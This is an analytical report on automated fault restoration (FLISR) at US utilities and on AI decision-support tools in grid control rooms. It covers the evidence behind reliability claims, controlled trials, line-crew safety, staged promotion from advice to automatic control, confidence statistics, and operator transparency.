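Duke Energy Florida and Florida Power & Light (FPL) both credit self-healing technology with preventing many outages in 2025. T&D World's *Duke Energy's Smart, Self-Healing Technology Avoids More Than 280,000 Extended Power Outages* also reports that Duke's customers avoided more than 300,000 hours of outage time. FPL claims more than 1.6 million avoided interruptions in its press release, *Annual Distribution Reliability Report* (2026). Neither announcement explains how the company estimated what would have happened without the technology.

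The official figures show that service improved. According to Duke Energy Florida's *2025 Annual Service Reliability Report* (2026), the average customer was without power for 64.4 minutes in 2025, down from 87.9 in 2020, not counting outages that the state allows utilities to exclude, such as those caused by hurricanes. Interruptions per customer fell from 0.94 to 0.82. By the end of 2025, Duke's self-healing systems covered about 1.7 million customers, more than twice as many as in 2020.

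Duke's claimed saving of 300,000 hours is 18 million minutes, or about nine minutes for each of its roughly two million customers. Even if it all came from equipment installed since 2020, it would explain less than 40 percent of the 23.5-minute improvement. The claim about the number of outages is harder to reconcile with the official figures. Avoiding 280,000 interruptions amounts to 0.14 per customer, more than the whole decline of 0.12 since 2020, when many customers already had the technology. If the claim is right, Duke's customers would have had more interruptions in 2025 without the technology than they had in 2020, despite the company's other improvements. This could be true if other causes of outages grew worse or if many of the avoided interruptions fell on excluded days, but the estimate may also be too high.

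The weather also helped. Extreme weather, which the state excludes from its adjusted figures, left the average Duke customer without power for 2,105.6 minutes in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025. Milder conditions probably also improved the adjusted figures, which still include ordinary thunderstorms. In its filing, Duke attributes a 25.1 percent fall in vegetation-related outages and a 10.9 percent fall in weather-related ones to storms having less impact. The Alachua Chronicle's *Duke Energy Florida highlights record-low outage time for customers in 2025* quotes the company as acknowledging that "Mother Nature spared us last year."

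Duke's plans for its worst lines show how difficult it is to isolate the effect of one upgrade. Line A124 received a self-healing system in 2025, and crews trimmed trees along its side branches the same year. The company plans more trimming and an infrared inspection in 2026. If A124 has fewer outages that year, the self-healing system will be one of several possible reasons, including luck. FPL's improvements also overlap. It has strengthened or buried 85 percent of its main power lines and clears trees along about 17,500 miles of line a year.

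FPL's claim is also larger, at about 0.27 avoided interruptions per customer, almost twice Duke's figure. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Review of Florida's Investor-Owned Electric Utilities 2024 Service Reliability Reports* (2025) counts 3.31 million interruptions at FPL in 2024, after exclusions. If the 2025 total was similar, FPL is claiming that its devices prevented about a third of the interruptions its customers would otherwise have had, compared with about a seventh at Duke. FPL may have better equipment or more faults that rerouting can help with, or its estimate may be more generous.

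These figures are hard to compare with those in the 2014 study because Florida counts every interruption of one minute or longer. A system that restores power in three minutes would reduce the number of customers counted as interrupted under the five-minute rule, but not under Florida's.

Hurricanes are a harder test of automated restoration. Duke says that self-healing technology saved about 5.3 million customer-hours of outages during Debby, Helene and Milton in 2024. Its customers still lost power for 70.6 million customer-hours in named storms that year, so even if Duke's estimate is right, the technology prevented only about 7 percent of the outage time that would otherwise have occurred. EPRI concluded in 2015 that automated restoration helps in minor and major storms but not once damage becomes catastrophic, presumably because the neighbouring lines are down too.

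### What a controlled comparison would need

A utility could learn much more by choosing at random which lines get FLISR first. No company can equip its whole network at once, so some customers have to wait anyway. National Grid had about 9 percent of its New York customers on FLISR lines in March 2025 and aims for 60 percent, according to T&D World. It could list the suitable lines, install FLISR on a random half, and compare outages on the two halves until the second half gets it too. Both halves would have the same weather and, on average, the same bad luck with outages before the trial.

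The utility would have to assign connected lines to the same group, because a line with fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) software might otherwise draw power from a line in the comparison group and affect its outages. Both groups should also have the same tree trimming and repair crews. To measure what the software adds, the comparison group would need the same remote-controlled switches, with operators choosing how to use them. The comparison group could keep its old equipment if the aim were to measure the value of the whole project.

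Staff should time every interruption to the second, including those too short for the official figures, and record every wrong operation and failure to act. The trial would need many groups of lines and probably several years, since a single storm can cause a large share of a year's outages. The results still might not apply to another company. Southern Company, for example, needed 20 templates for its lines where vendors had offered two or three.

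A simulation can run the same fault with and without the tool, which no field trial can do. Brian Deaver, who manages research on distribution operations at EPRI, told T&D World in January 2026 that there were no standardised performance tests for FLISR. EPRI is developing test cases, partly because solar panels and batteries can now feed power into a line from within, which makes faults harder to isolate. Good results would show that the software chooses the right switches in the simulated cases, but not that the radios and batteries will work during a storm.

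### Why line crews may judge it differently

Managers see FLISR's effects mainly in annual reliability figures, and many states tie financial rewards to those figures. But line crews work within reach of the wires it switches, and EPRI lists contact with medium-voltage lines as a leading cause of serious injuries and deaths. Crews care less about sparing thousands of customers a few minutes of outage than about the chance that a line will become live unexpectedly.

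Switching can also make work on live lines more dangerous. IBEW 104's *OSHE Field Guidance* (2025), written for members of a line workers' union, describes hazards that any rerouting of power can create, though it does not discuss FLISR. When tie switches open or close, or power starts to arrive from another direction, the same job at the same pole may have different protection from one day to the next. Depending on its settings, a protective device may cut off a fault in 2 to 6 cycles of the alternating current (at most a tenth of a second in the United States) or take 20 to 60 cycles or more (a third of a second to a second or more). An electric arc releases more energy the longer it lasts, so the delay can make a survivable accident fatal.

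Utilities disagree about whether to leave FLISR running during and after severe storms. Of eight utilities whose practices EPRI reported, four left it on throughout, three switched it off once a storm became severe or repairs began, and one opened some of its switches before a major storm and locked them. Those who would switch it off worry that it could energise fallen wires, and that visiting crews from other companies may not know the lines can switch themselves. Those who would leave it on reply that crews must treat every fallen wire as live anyway, and that fuses and other automatic devices already connect and disconnect lines without warning. Treating every fallen wire as live is a sound rule, but FLISR can still add risk, because crews sometimes make mistakes and each unexpected switching operation is another chance for a mistake to be fatal.

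Protecting crews can also add to the outage time that managers see. Duke Energy Florida's filing has an outage category called "Hot Line Tag", the usual name for a restriction that stops a line from switching back on automatically while people work on it. The filing does not define the category, but it probably covers outages in which such a restriction kept the power off. The 104 outages in this category in 2025 totaled 5.95 million customer-minutes, or about 57,000 each, compared with 3,300 for the average outage. A manager could reasonably want to reduce those minutes, even though a crew could see them as evidence that the protection worked.

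The evidence that persuades managers does little to address the crews' concern, because the Department of Energy's study did not measure crew safety. Even if none of its 266 operations endangered anyone, the true rate of dangerous operations could be as high as 1.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. A utility with 1,000 operations a year could then expect up to 11 dangerous ones. The study also found that field staff needed the most time to learn the new equipment and gain confidence in it. Utilities could give them better grounds for confidence by recording every time FLISR energised a line unexpectedly, even if nobody was hurt, and by letting crews confirm for themselves that it cannot switch the line they are working on.

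## Trial operation and the step from advice to action

A utility can introduce automatic switching in stages. It can first run the tool without letting it control the grid, then let it act with an operator's approval, and later let it act alone. Managers can use the record from each stage to decide on the next, but some mistakes go undetected at each stage.

### What each mode can reveal

In shadow operation, a tool runs on live data, but its output has no effect on the system. In acknowledgement mode, the tool proposes an action and a person must approve it before it goes ahead. In automatic mode, the tool acts without prior approval.

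Shadow operation shows whether the software can cope with late or missing readings and how often it would have warned or advised an operator. It is a nearly complete test of a demand forecast, because anyone can compare the forecast with actual demand a few hours later, but a much weaker test of a tool that recommends actions. If FLISR would have closed one tie switch and the operator closed another, the data show only what followed the operator's choice. Engineers can simulate the other choice, but the simulation may contain the same errors about the grid as the tool.

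Shadow operation can miss problems caused by rooftop solar. Solar panels and batteries must disconnect during an outage, and they take anywhere from seconds to minutes to reconnect, according to *Considerations for Automatic Outage Restoration in Distribution Systems With Distributed Energy Resources*. Suppose a section of line drew 1.5 megawatts before a fault while its own solar panels supplied another megawatt. When power returns, the section draws 2.5 megawatts until the panels reconnect. A neighbouring line with 2 megawatts to spare would look adequate before the transfer but would then be overloaded. FLISR could propose transferring the section to that line many times in shadow operation, and no one would see the overload unless an operator happened to make the same transfer.

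Acknowledgement mode shows how the grid responds, but only to plans that operators approve. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 plans and 50 are bad. Operators reject 40 of the bad ones and approve everything else. Of the 960 plans that go ahead, 10 fail, or about 1 percent. In automatic mode, all 50 bad plans would go ahead, and the failure rate would be 5 percent. A fair record of the tool's performance must therefore count the bad plans that operators stopped as failures. It must also distinguish them from good plans that operators rejected by mistake, which requires a simulation or a later review.

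Only automatic mode shows how the tool performs at full speed with nobody filtering its plans, but the tool's mistakes then reach customers and crews. Operators also stop working out their own plans, so there are fewer to compare with the tool's.

Commercial software for fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) can let a utility give the same program different authority on different lines. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes an automatic mode and a manual mode. In manual mode, the software writes the switching plan and an operator must execute it. A "restore only" mode lets a line help restore power to neighbouring lines after a fault but prevents FLISR from responding to faults on the line itself.

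### NSTAR's 166 restoration loops

NSTAR, the Massachusetts utility, is the clearest documented case of a power company moving from advice to action in stages. Gilbert, Gelbien and Rogers (2009) set out the plan in *A Truly “Self-Healing” Distribution Grid Requires Technology AND Operational Change*, while Gelbien was the company's vice president of engineering. They wrote that the stages were meant to test each higher level of automation safely and to get advice and acceptance from operations staff.

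In Mode 1, which NSTAR already used, operators worked out how to restore power and moved the switches by remote control. In Mode 2, which NSTAR called "Operational Acknowledgement Mode", the computer diagnosed the fault and recommended a sequence of switching steps, which the operator could override. In Mode 3, the computer carried out the steps itself. NSTAR's plan had no separate stage of shadow operation, although engineers first tried Mode 2 on five simulated restoration loops, which are groups of lines that can supply one another through tie switches.

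NSTAR did not originally intend to automate everything. In 2009 it had 10 overhead circuits in Mode 2 and none in Mode 3. By the end of the project, it planned to have 615 overhead and 138 underground circuits in Mode 3 and to keep 160 overhead circuits in Mode 2. Gilbert and colleagues expected that giving up control of the restoration process would be a significant change for experienced operators, who would need to watch the automation work in order to build trust in it.

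The U.S. Department of Energy reports that NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops in Mode 2 (acknowledgement) and moved them to Mode 3 (automatic) in 2013. This is good evidence that a utility can move a whole programme to automatic mode after such a test, but weaker evidence that each loop performed well enough to justify the move. The department does not report how many real faults the loops handled in Mode 2, how many plans operators rejected, or whether any loop had to repeat its test. A local problem, such as the gaps in NSTAR's radio coverage, can affect one loop without appearing in the records of the others.

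### CenterPoint kept the operator

In 2014, CenterPoint Energy still required operator approval. It wanted to automate fully but said it first needed more experience to be sure that the field devices and central software met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. It planned to test full automation on a limited number of substations and lines before extending it.

By then, CenterPoint had counted more than 1,000 outage events since 2011 in which the system had helped, according to Greentech Media's *How CenterPoint’s Integrated Smart Grid Is Paying Off*. Kenny Mercado, then in charge of electric operations, described confidence in the technology as spreading in stages, from 10 people to 100 and eventually 1,000. He was talking about the whole smart-grid project, and the number of people who use a system is a poor measure of how often it is right. An executive at ABB, which supplied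 the equipment, said the system could isolate a fault and close a tie switch in 108 milliseconds. That leaves no time for an operator to approve the switching, but it describes what the equipment can do, and CenterPoint may have used it differently.

Later documents suggest that the company moved slowly. In April 2024, Guidehouse's *Independent Analysis and Review of CenterPoint Energy Houston Electric, LLC's Resiliency Plan* recommended that CenterPoint analyse the benefits of "transitioning to fully automated" schemes for new switches and possibly for existing ones, so the company had probably not yet made the change. After Hurricane Beryl that July, PA's *CenterPoint Beryl After Action Final Report* found that crews still isolated most damage by operating switches manually in the field. A typical line had one remotely controlled switch at its midpoint and one at a tie to another line.

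CenterPoint installed more than 5,150 automated reliability and switching devices after the hurricane, according to T&D World's *From Beryl to Better*. CenterPoint Energy's *2026-2028 Systemwide Resiliency Plan* (2025) promises devices "capable of self-healing" on all the lines that serve the most customers. But these devices can also wait for an operator's command. In *Direct Testimony of Deryl Tumlinson*, the vice president of distribution operations told the Texas regulator in January 2025 that the switches "may be operated automatically or remotely", so it is unclear how many of CenterPoint's lines now restore themselves without approval.

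Neither utility appears to have published its criteria for promotion. NSTAR's paper gives target numbers of circuits for each mode but not the number of successful restorations a circuit must complete first. CenterPoint's "requirements for accuracy and reliability" may include such a number, but the public cannot check. National Grid, a newer case, also appears to have published no criteria. According to an abstract from DISTRIBUTECH, a power-industry conference, it has built its own FLISR system, which reroutes power autonomously and covers lines serving 20 percent of its Massachusetts customers. The abstract lists successes and challenges as topics but mentions no test that a line had to pass.

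### Cooling a data centre and running a distillation column

Learning software has also moved from advice to action in two cases outside the grid. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by about 40 percent. The software recommended settings, and staff applied them. In 2018, Google let it control the cooling directly in several data centres, partly to reduce the workload of acknowledgement mode, because operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

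Google added several safeguards. Every five minutes, the software predicted the effects of possible actions and chose one that should save energy within safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checked each instruction against limits that operators had set. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary control rules served as a backup. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months.

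In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested a learning controller at a chemical plant owned by JSR. The controller ran a distillation column for 35 days without human intervention. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage that part of the process. Engineers had trained the controller on a simulator and checked its behaviour before connecting it to the real valves. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control.

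Both sets of results come from companies with an interest in success, and both processes tolerate errors better than a power grid does. A data centre warms up over minutes, which gives a backup system time to take over, but a wrong switching operation on a grid can energise a wire within a fraction of a second.

These trials also test a controller less thoroughly than the number of decisions suggests. A controller that acts every five minutes makes more than 10,000 decisions in 35 days, but each decision starts from nearly the same conditions as the previous one, so the trial is closer to a test of one winter month than to 10,000 separate tests. Yokogawa's year of use before formal adoption was valuable mainly because it included other seasons.

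### How much a clean record proves

If a tool fails with probability p each time it acts, and its failures are independent, the chance of n operations without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is the value at which n operations would have only a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 operations without a failure, the failure rate may therefore still be as high as 1 percent. For small n, the exact solution is better.

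| Clean operations | Failure rate may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but a manager who promotes a tool after 25 good plans has not ruled out an error rate of one in nine. One failure in 300 operations raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and it takes roughly 475 operations in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 percent.

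The number of clean operations a utility should require depends on how much outage time automatic mode would save and how much a bad plan would add. In the earlier fault, FLISR could restore power to 600 customers in one minute, or in six if an operator had to approve the plan. Dropping the approval saves 3,000 customer-minutes each time the plan is good. If a bad plan would overload the neighbouring line and cut off 2,000 more customers for 90 minutes, it would add 180,000 customer-minutes. Automatic mode would then reduce total outage time only if fewer than one plan in 61 was a bad one that the operator would have stopped. The utility would need about 180 plans in a row without such a case to be 95 percent confident of that.

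If each of NSTAR's 166 loops had handled one fault in Mode 2, and operators had found nothing wrong with any plan, the combined record would have fallen just short of this standard. The record of any single loop would have been almost useless, since one clean operation cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 95 percent. Combining the records is reasonable for assessing the risk of mistakes in the shared software, but not the risk of a bad radio link at one switch. Customer-minutes also do not measure the danger to line crews. A utility that takes this danger into account would need a much longer record, or a safeguard that does not depend on the software's choices.

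### When the rule fails

The 3/n rule holds only if future operations resemble past ones. If only 5 of the 300 clean operations took place in severe storms, the failure rate in such storms could still be as high as 45 percent. Conditions can also change gradually. A FLISR record from 2015 is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a neighbourhood where many residents have since installed rooftop solar panels, even if nobody has changed the software or the switches.

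The rule also assumes independent cases. Suppose the 300 operations happened during 10 storms, and the most likely cause of failure is a collapse of the radio network, which would affect every operation in the same storm. For that kind of failure, the utility has 10 cases rather than 300, and the limit is 26 percent. The same problem arises if engineers test one standard design on many similar lines.

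Software updates are the most serious problem for AI tools. If a control room has 25 relevant events a month and its vendor replaces the model every month, no version will accumulate more than 25 clean operations. After a year the log will contain 300 successes, but the current version could still fail 11 percent of the time. Google's cooling system has the same problem, because it saved more energy after nine months by continuing to learn, and so was not quite the same software that had passed the first test.

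This problem is older than machine learning. The U.S. Department of Energy found that automated grid devices need more frequent software and firmware upgrades than traditional equipment, and often more field tests as a result. Pepco Holdings was moving towards remote upgrades to save time in the field, but a company that upgrades remotely can be tempted to skip the test that used to come with a technician's visit. CenterPoint was due to move FLISR to a new management system in March 2015, so part of its record of 1,000 outage events came from software that it then replaced.

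After an update, engineers can preserve part of the record by running the new version on saved data from every past event. If it proposes a different action in 12 of 300 cases, people can examine those 12, and the old results still apply to the rest. This works well for a program with fixed rules, where engineers can also see which lines of code changed. It is less reassuring for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations that none of the saved cases cover. If an AI assistant is built on a commercial language model, the vendor may also be able to change the model without telling the control room.

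A utility can instead freeze a version and use it for years. It then builds up a meaningful record, but gives up improvements and may miss security fixes. For a tool with the authority to switch power lines, freezing the part that chooses actions seems the better choice, provided the utility can still repair the software around it.

### Routine days and rare ones

There are strong reasons to give a tool authority step by step. Its mistakes do little harm while a person can stop them, and operators have time to learn where it performs poorly. Engineers can use the rejected plans to find what needs repair. The utility can also stop at the last stage the evidence supports, as NSTAR planned to do on 160 circuits. Starting in automatic mode would provide better evidence about automatic operation, but it would put customers and crews at risk.

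Critics can reply that almost all of this record comes from routine days, while the worst danger lies in rare ones. PA found that nearly 78 percent of CenterPoint's overhead lines locked out during Hurricane Beryl, meaning their breakers opened and stayed open. If those lockouts had been spread at random, a healthy section with one neighbouring line would have had only a 22 percent chance of that neighbour being live. Rerouting power around a single fallen tree is a different problem, and a long record of doing it well might even do harm by persuading managers to leave the tool in charge when a hurricane arrives.

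Simulated emergencies are a partial answer. Georgia Power, a Southern Company utility, built a simulator that was independent of both its control system and its FLISR software. Staff used it to test vendors' software in different scenarios and to train operators, and it removed the need for field trials. A simulator can run 300 hurricanes in a week, but it includes only the problems its designers thought of. If nobody has modelled the delay before solar panels reconnect, a tool that mishandles that delay will still pass.

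Engineers can also set hard limits that the tool cannot override. In an Oracle training text, automatic execution depends on a solution that causes no overloads. Such a rule protects against bad choices by the software that ranks the options, even in untested situations. But the rule can fail if the numbers it uses are wrong. Pepco Holdings' program checked for overloads using the load before the fault, a figure that solar panels can make too low. A separate device that measures the actual current and disconnects the line would still work in that case.

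The remaining safeguard is to return to manual control when conditions leave the range that the record covers. Oracle's software has a mode, triggered by a designated grid measurement, that disables FLISR during load shedding. CenterPoint lets its staff block automatic reclosing on lines where fire authorities have declared a high threat, according to Guidehouse's *Independent Analysis and Review of CenterPoint Energy Houston Electric, LLC's System Resiliency*. Both triggers are simple and come from outside the tool. This is an advantage because a tool that had to detect unfamiliar conditions itself might miss them for the same reason that it chose a bad plan.

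Returning control to operators can be risky, however. They get the work back when the workload is highest, perhaps after months of little practice and reduced attention. A handover is safer before a storm, when the forecast crosses a set limit, than during it. The utility should also have enough staff to run the control room for a day without the tool. If it cannot, operators would be unable to take over fully, and it would be safer to keep a few simple automatic functions running under tight limits.

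### Rules for promotion and demotion

A utility should write its criteria before the trial starts, because people who have spent two years on a project will find reasons to call any record good enough. The criteria should specify how many cases the tool needs in each kind of weather and on each type of line, and how many bad plans are acceptable, including those that operators stopped. The utility should also specify who decides, and the operators who will work with the tool should have a say.

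A system can be allowed to act on its own in some conditions and not others. A FLISR program might act alone on single faults in ordinary weather, require approval when two lines are out, and only give information during a hurricane. Varying the mode this way fits the evidence better than using one mode for the whole network, as long as operators can see at a glance which mode applies to which line.

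There should also be rules for reducing the tool's authority. If an operation endangers a crew, automatic mode should end on every line that shares the same software until engineers find the cause. After an update, engineers should run the new version on the saved cases and in shadow operation for a period. If any of its plans differ in ways they cannot explain, the tool should return to acknowledgement mode. Engineers should also review the affected lines when solar panels are added or a line is rebuilt. An operator on shift should be able to withdraw the tool's authority immediately, without first proving that it was wrong.

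## Explanations and the operator's own checks

In acknowledgement mode, an operator has to judge each plan before it goes ahead, sometimes within minutes. Developers often try to help by making their tools "transparent", but they use this word for several different things. A tool can show what it is doing, why it recommends an action, or its own estimate of the chance that the advice is right. It can also give operators a way to check the advice independently, which is the only one of these that tests whether the advice is right.

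### One recommendation for an overloaded line

Suppose a forecast shows that line A will carry 108 percent of its limit at six this evening, and a tool recommends splitting a substation in two. The lines that meet at a substation connect to a shared metal bar. Opening a breaker in the middle of the bar splits it in two, so power can no longer cross between the halves and takes different routes through the grid. The split costs almost nothing, and the operator can reverse it by closing the breaker.

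| Kind of information | What the operator sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool is doing | Open the middle breaker at 17:30, using the 14:00 forecast | Whether the split will help |
| Why | The split moves power from line A to line B | Whether line B can carry it |
| How confident it is | 90 percent confident that line A will stay within its limit | Whether the 90 percent is accurate |
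| An independent check | A power-flow simulation puts line A at 94 percent and line B at 88 percent | Whether the simulator's model of the grid is accurate |

The operator then runs contingency analysis on the new layout and finds that if line C fails, line B will reach 112 percent of its limit. The plan is bad, even though the explanation was true and the split does move power from A to B. The same explanation could have been true of a good plan, so it could not help the operator judge whether this one was good. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* between stories that rationalise a decision afterwards and explanations that provide testable evidence.

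The other kinds of information are still useful. An operator who sees which breaker the tool recommends opening may know that a crew is working beside it. An operator who knows the reason for the split can check line B first, which makes the check faster.

Operators at RTE, the French transmission company, already work this way without such a tool. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how these operators mostly explore solutions by hand, guided by experience, and validate their decision in a simulator. A new tool could fit into this routine by loading its plan directly into the simulator.

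A simulation can still repeat the tool's mistakes if both use the same data. Suppose 10 plans are bad, 7 because the tool did not account for the failure of another line and 3 because the grid model shows a breaker in the wrong position. A simulator that uses the same model will catch the 7 but pass the 3, however often the operator runs it. To catch those 3, the operator needs information from outside the model, such as a meter reading that conflicts with the model or a call to the substation. Errors in the forecast need a different test, such as rerunning the simulation with less wind.

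### What nuclear crews gained from seeing the automation

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether it helps operators to see what automation is doing. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole nuclear plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what the automation of individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation included controllers that regulate temperature or pressure, interlocks that block dangerous actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

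The third experiment did not reproduce this benefit. In that experiment, software took control of the plant and carried out its procedures, while separate displays showed what the software was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the principle to automation that works like an agent.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment that is apparently this third one. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power, and operators helped when systems failed. The operators had not worked before with automation that controlled a whole plant. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. The displays may have failed to help because the operators were still learning a new job, or because so much else was changing.

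Too much information is another possible reason. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. A display that shows why a pump stopped gives the operator information they already want, whereas software that runs a whole start-up produces a stream of actions, most of which need no response.

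Hiding automation can be much worse. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. Boeing expected MCAS to work without the pilots' help and left it out of their operating manual. Faulty sensors triggered it before two fatal crashes, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand. But Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should always reveal automation. Electronic stability control in cars also works silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. The difference is presumably that drivers rarely need to correct it, while the MAX pilots had to overcome MCAS within minutes.

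Evidence from other fields is more favourable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, without increasing mental workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. Grid operators respond to proposals in acknowledgement mode. However, about half of the experiments involved military tasks and only one involved nuclear power, and the results varied with the task and with how well the displays integrated the new information.

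Eight of the 17 studies used the same design model, which adds information in layers: first the automation's goals, then its reasons, then the results it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for this model unconvincing. Experimenters had placed the same kind of information in different layers, and few studies found clear effects on workload or awareness. A grid company therefore cannot assume that a display will help its operators just because it follows the model.

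### Advice that resembles the operator's own solution

Operators may also accept advice because it matches what they would have done themselves. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, who study air traffic control, call this match strategic conformance. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and a controller would normally turn one of them to pass behind the other. The controller may accept a tool's advice to make that turn more readily than advice to make one aircraft climb, even if both would keep the aircraft safely apart.

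This preference can be reasonable. A familiar solution is easier to check, and a controller who has used it before knows what to watch for afterwards. Agreement is also good evidence that an answer is right if the operator and the tool reach it independently. Suppose each picks the better of two plans 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 81 cases out of 100 and both wrong in one, so when they agree, they are right about 99 percent of the time.

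But if developers train a tool to imitate an operator, it may learn the operator's mistakes too. Agreement between the two is then much weaker evidence that they are right, and the tool's errors will be the ones this operator is least likely to notice. The operator also loses one benefit of a second opinion, the chance of seeing a better solution they would not have considered. A tool could instead show a familiar plan next to its best alternative, with simulated results for both.

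*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey completed by 66 seafarers, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants first looked at images of ships on collision courses and said what they would do. After forming their own opinion, they saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

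Participants in the survey found the assistant's output easy to understand, but it seldom changed what they intended to do. Their trust in the assistant was moderate and did not differ significantly between a simple encounter and a crowded one. The images came from a prepared script and the assistant's advice was always correct, so the survey cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone catch an error. The explanations were also poorly suited to checking its advice. An operator who learns that speed mattered more than rudder cannot tell from that whether the ships will miss each other. A chart of the ships' predicted paths would show this.

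In their written answers, some participants worried about faulty sensors and jammed satellite navigation. Others feared that an officer with such an assistant "would stop thinking by himself", or that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Asking for the officer's own plan first, as the survey did, might reduce that risk in training but would take too long in an emergency.

### GridOptions at TenneT

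TenneT's GridOptions gives operators several plans to compare. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, describe it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission company's control room. It checks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and searches for switching actions that would prevent them. The search keeps a varied set of good plans and rates them on several goals, such as safety and efficiency.

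An operator first looks at the hours when the current strategy would cause congestion and how heavily it would load each line. The operator then adds alternative strategies to the table, picks a promising one and opens the same detailed figures for it. Finally, a drawing of the substation shows which switches to move. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions.

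The detailed figures are more useful than a written justification because they would show whether a strategy relieves one line by overloading another. But GridOptions produces them, so they are not a fully independent check. If the forecast is wrong, every option may look better than it is.

The tool's only users, TenneT's eight senior operators, all took part in the evaluation. They worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and none of the operators failed. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Three operators then used the tool more freely and gave it a usability score of 92. They rated its workload at zero, which suggests the tasks were too easy to resemble a difficult shift.

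The score for trust was lower, at 69. The operators had little experience with AI tools and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. They were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential to support their work. They found the tool easy to use but were not ready to depend on it, which seems sensible for a new tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice. The evaluation therefore shows that operators can find and read its plans, but not whether they would reject a bad one.

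Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which operators can also guide the search. They listened to operators thinking aloud in two sessions in TenneT's control room, and found that decisions depended on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was. They therefore designed a different way of working for each timescale:

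- **In real time**, after an unexpected outage, the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes. The tool looks for a plan that would also withstand a further failure.
- **Later the same day**, the operator fixes the layout of one substation and asks the tool to deal with the remaining congestion. Repeating this builds a plan in stages, which the operator can carry out as conditions get worse.
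- **For the next day**, when weather forecasts disagree, the operator asks for plans for two forecasts and then has the tool test each plan against the other forecast.

Testing a plan against another forecast is the most useful of these for catching errors. A plan that works only in the weather it was designed for will fail the test, however well the tool explains it. Koster and colleagues also present a prototype screen that tracks the operator's requests and shows congestion up to 48 hours ahead, but they report no trial with operators. A trial should measure whether operators reject more bad plans when they can guide the search, because they might instead become attached to a plan they helped to make.

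### A tool that warns when it may fail

Operators cannot check everything, so it would help if a tool flagged the plans that most need checking. RTE built this idea into a 2021 competition for AI agents that run a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent must raise an alarm when it has low confidence in its own actions, and identify which of three areas the trouble will come from. About 100 participants entered the competition, which scored their agents on 24 simulated weeks.

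The timing of the alarm matters. Marot and colleagues assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. If the grid fails m minutes after an alarm, the agent scores

S = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 20 minutes before the failure therefore scores 40 for the right area and 27 for the wrong one. Alarms less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead do not count, and a failure with no useful alarm costs 200 points.

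The designers gave the simulated operator an attention budget to stop agents from raising alarms constantly. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, so an agent can raise at most about 13 alarms in a week. Each useful alarm covers a 50-minute window, so 13 alarms cover at most 11 of the week's 168 hours, and an agent that raised them at random would miss most failures.

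The scoring still gives an agent the full 100 points whenever the grid survives, even if the agent raised several unnecessary alarms that week. The competition also represents the operator only as a number for attention that recovers at a fixed rate, unlike real attention. A real operator who got a warning might prevent the failure, or might ignore the warning after too many false alarms. The competition can therefore show whether software can predict its own failures, but not whether people will use the predictions well.

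An experiment with 131 students suggests that confidence labels are difficult to use well. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a decision aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When its confidence was lower, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. They also took longer and felt a greater workload. Overall, students who saw the confidence labels did no better than those who did not.

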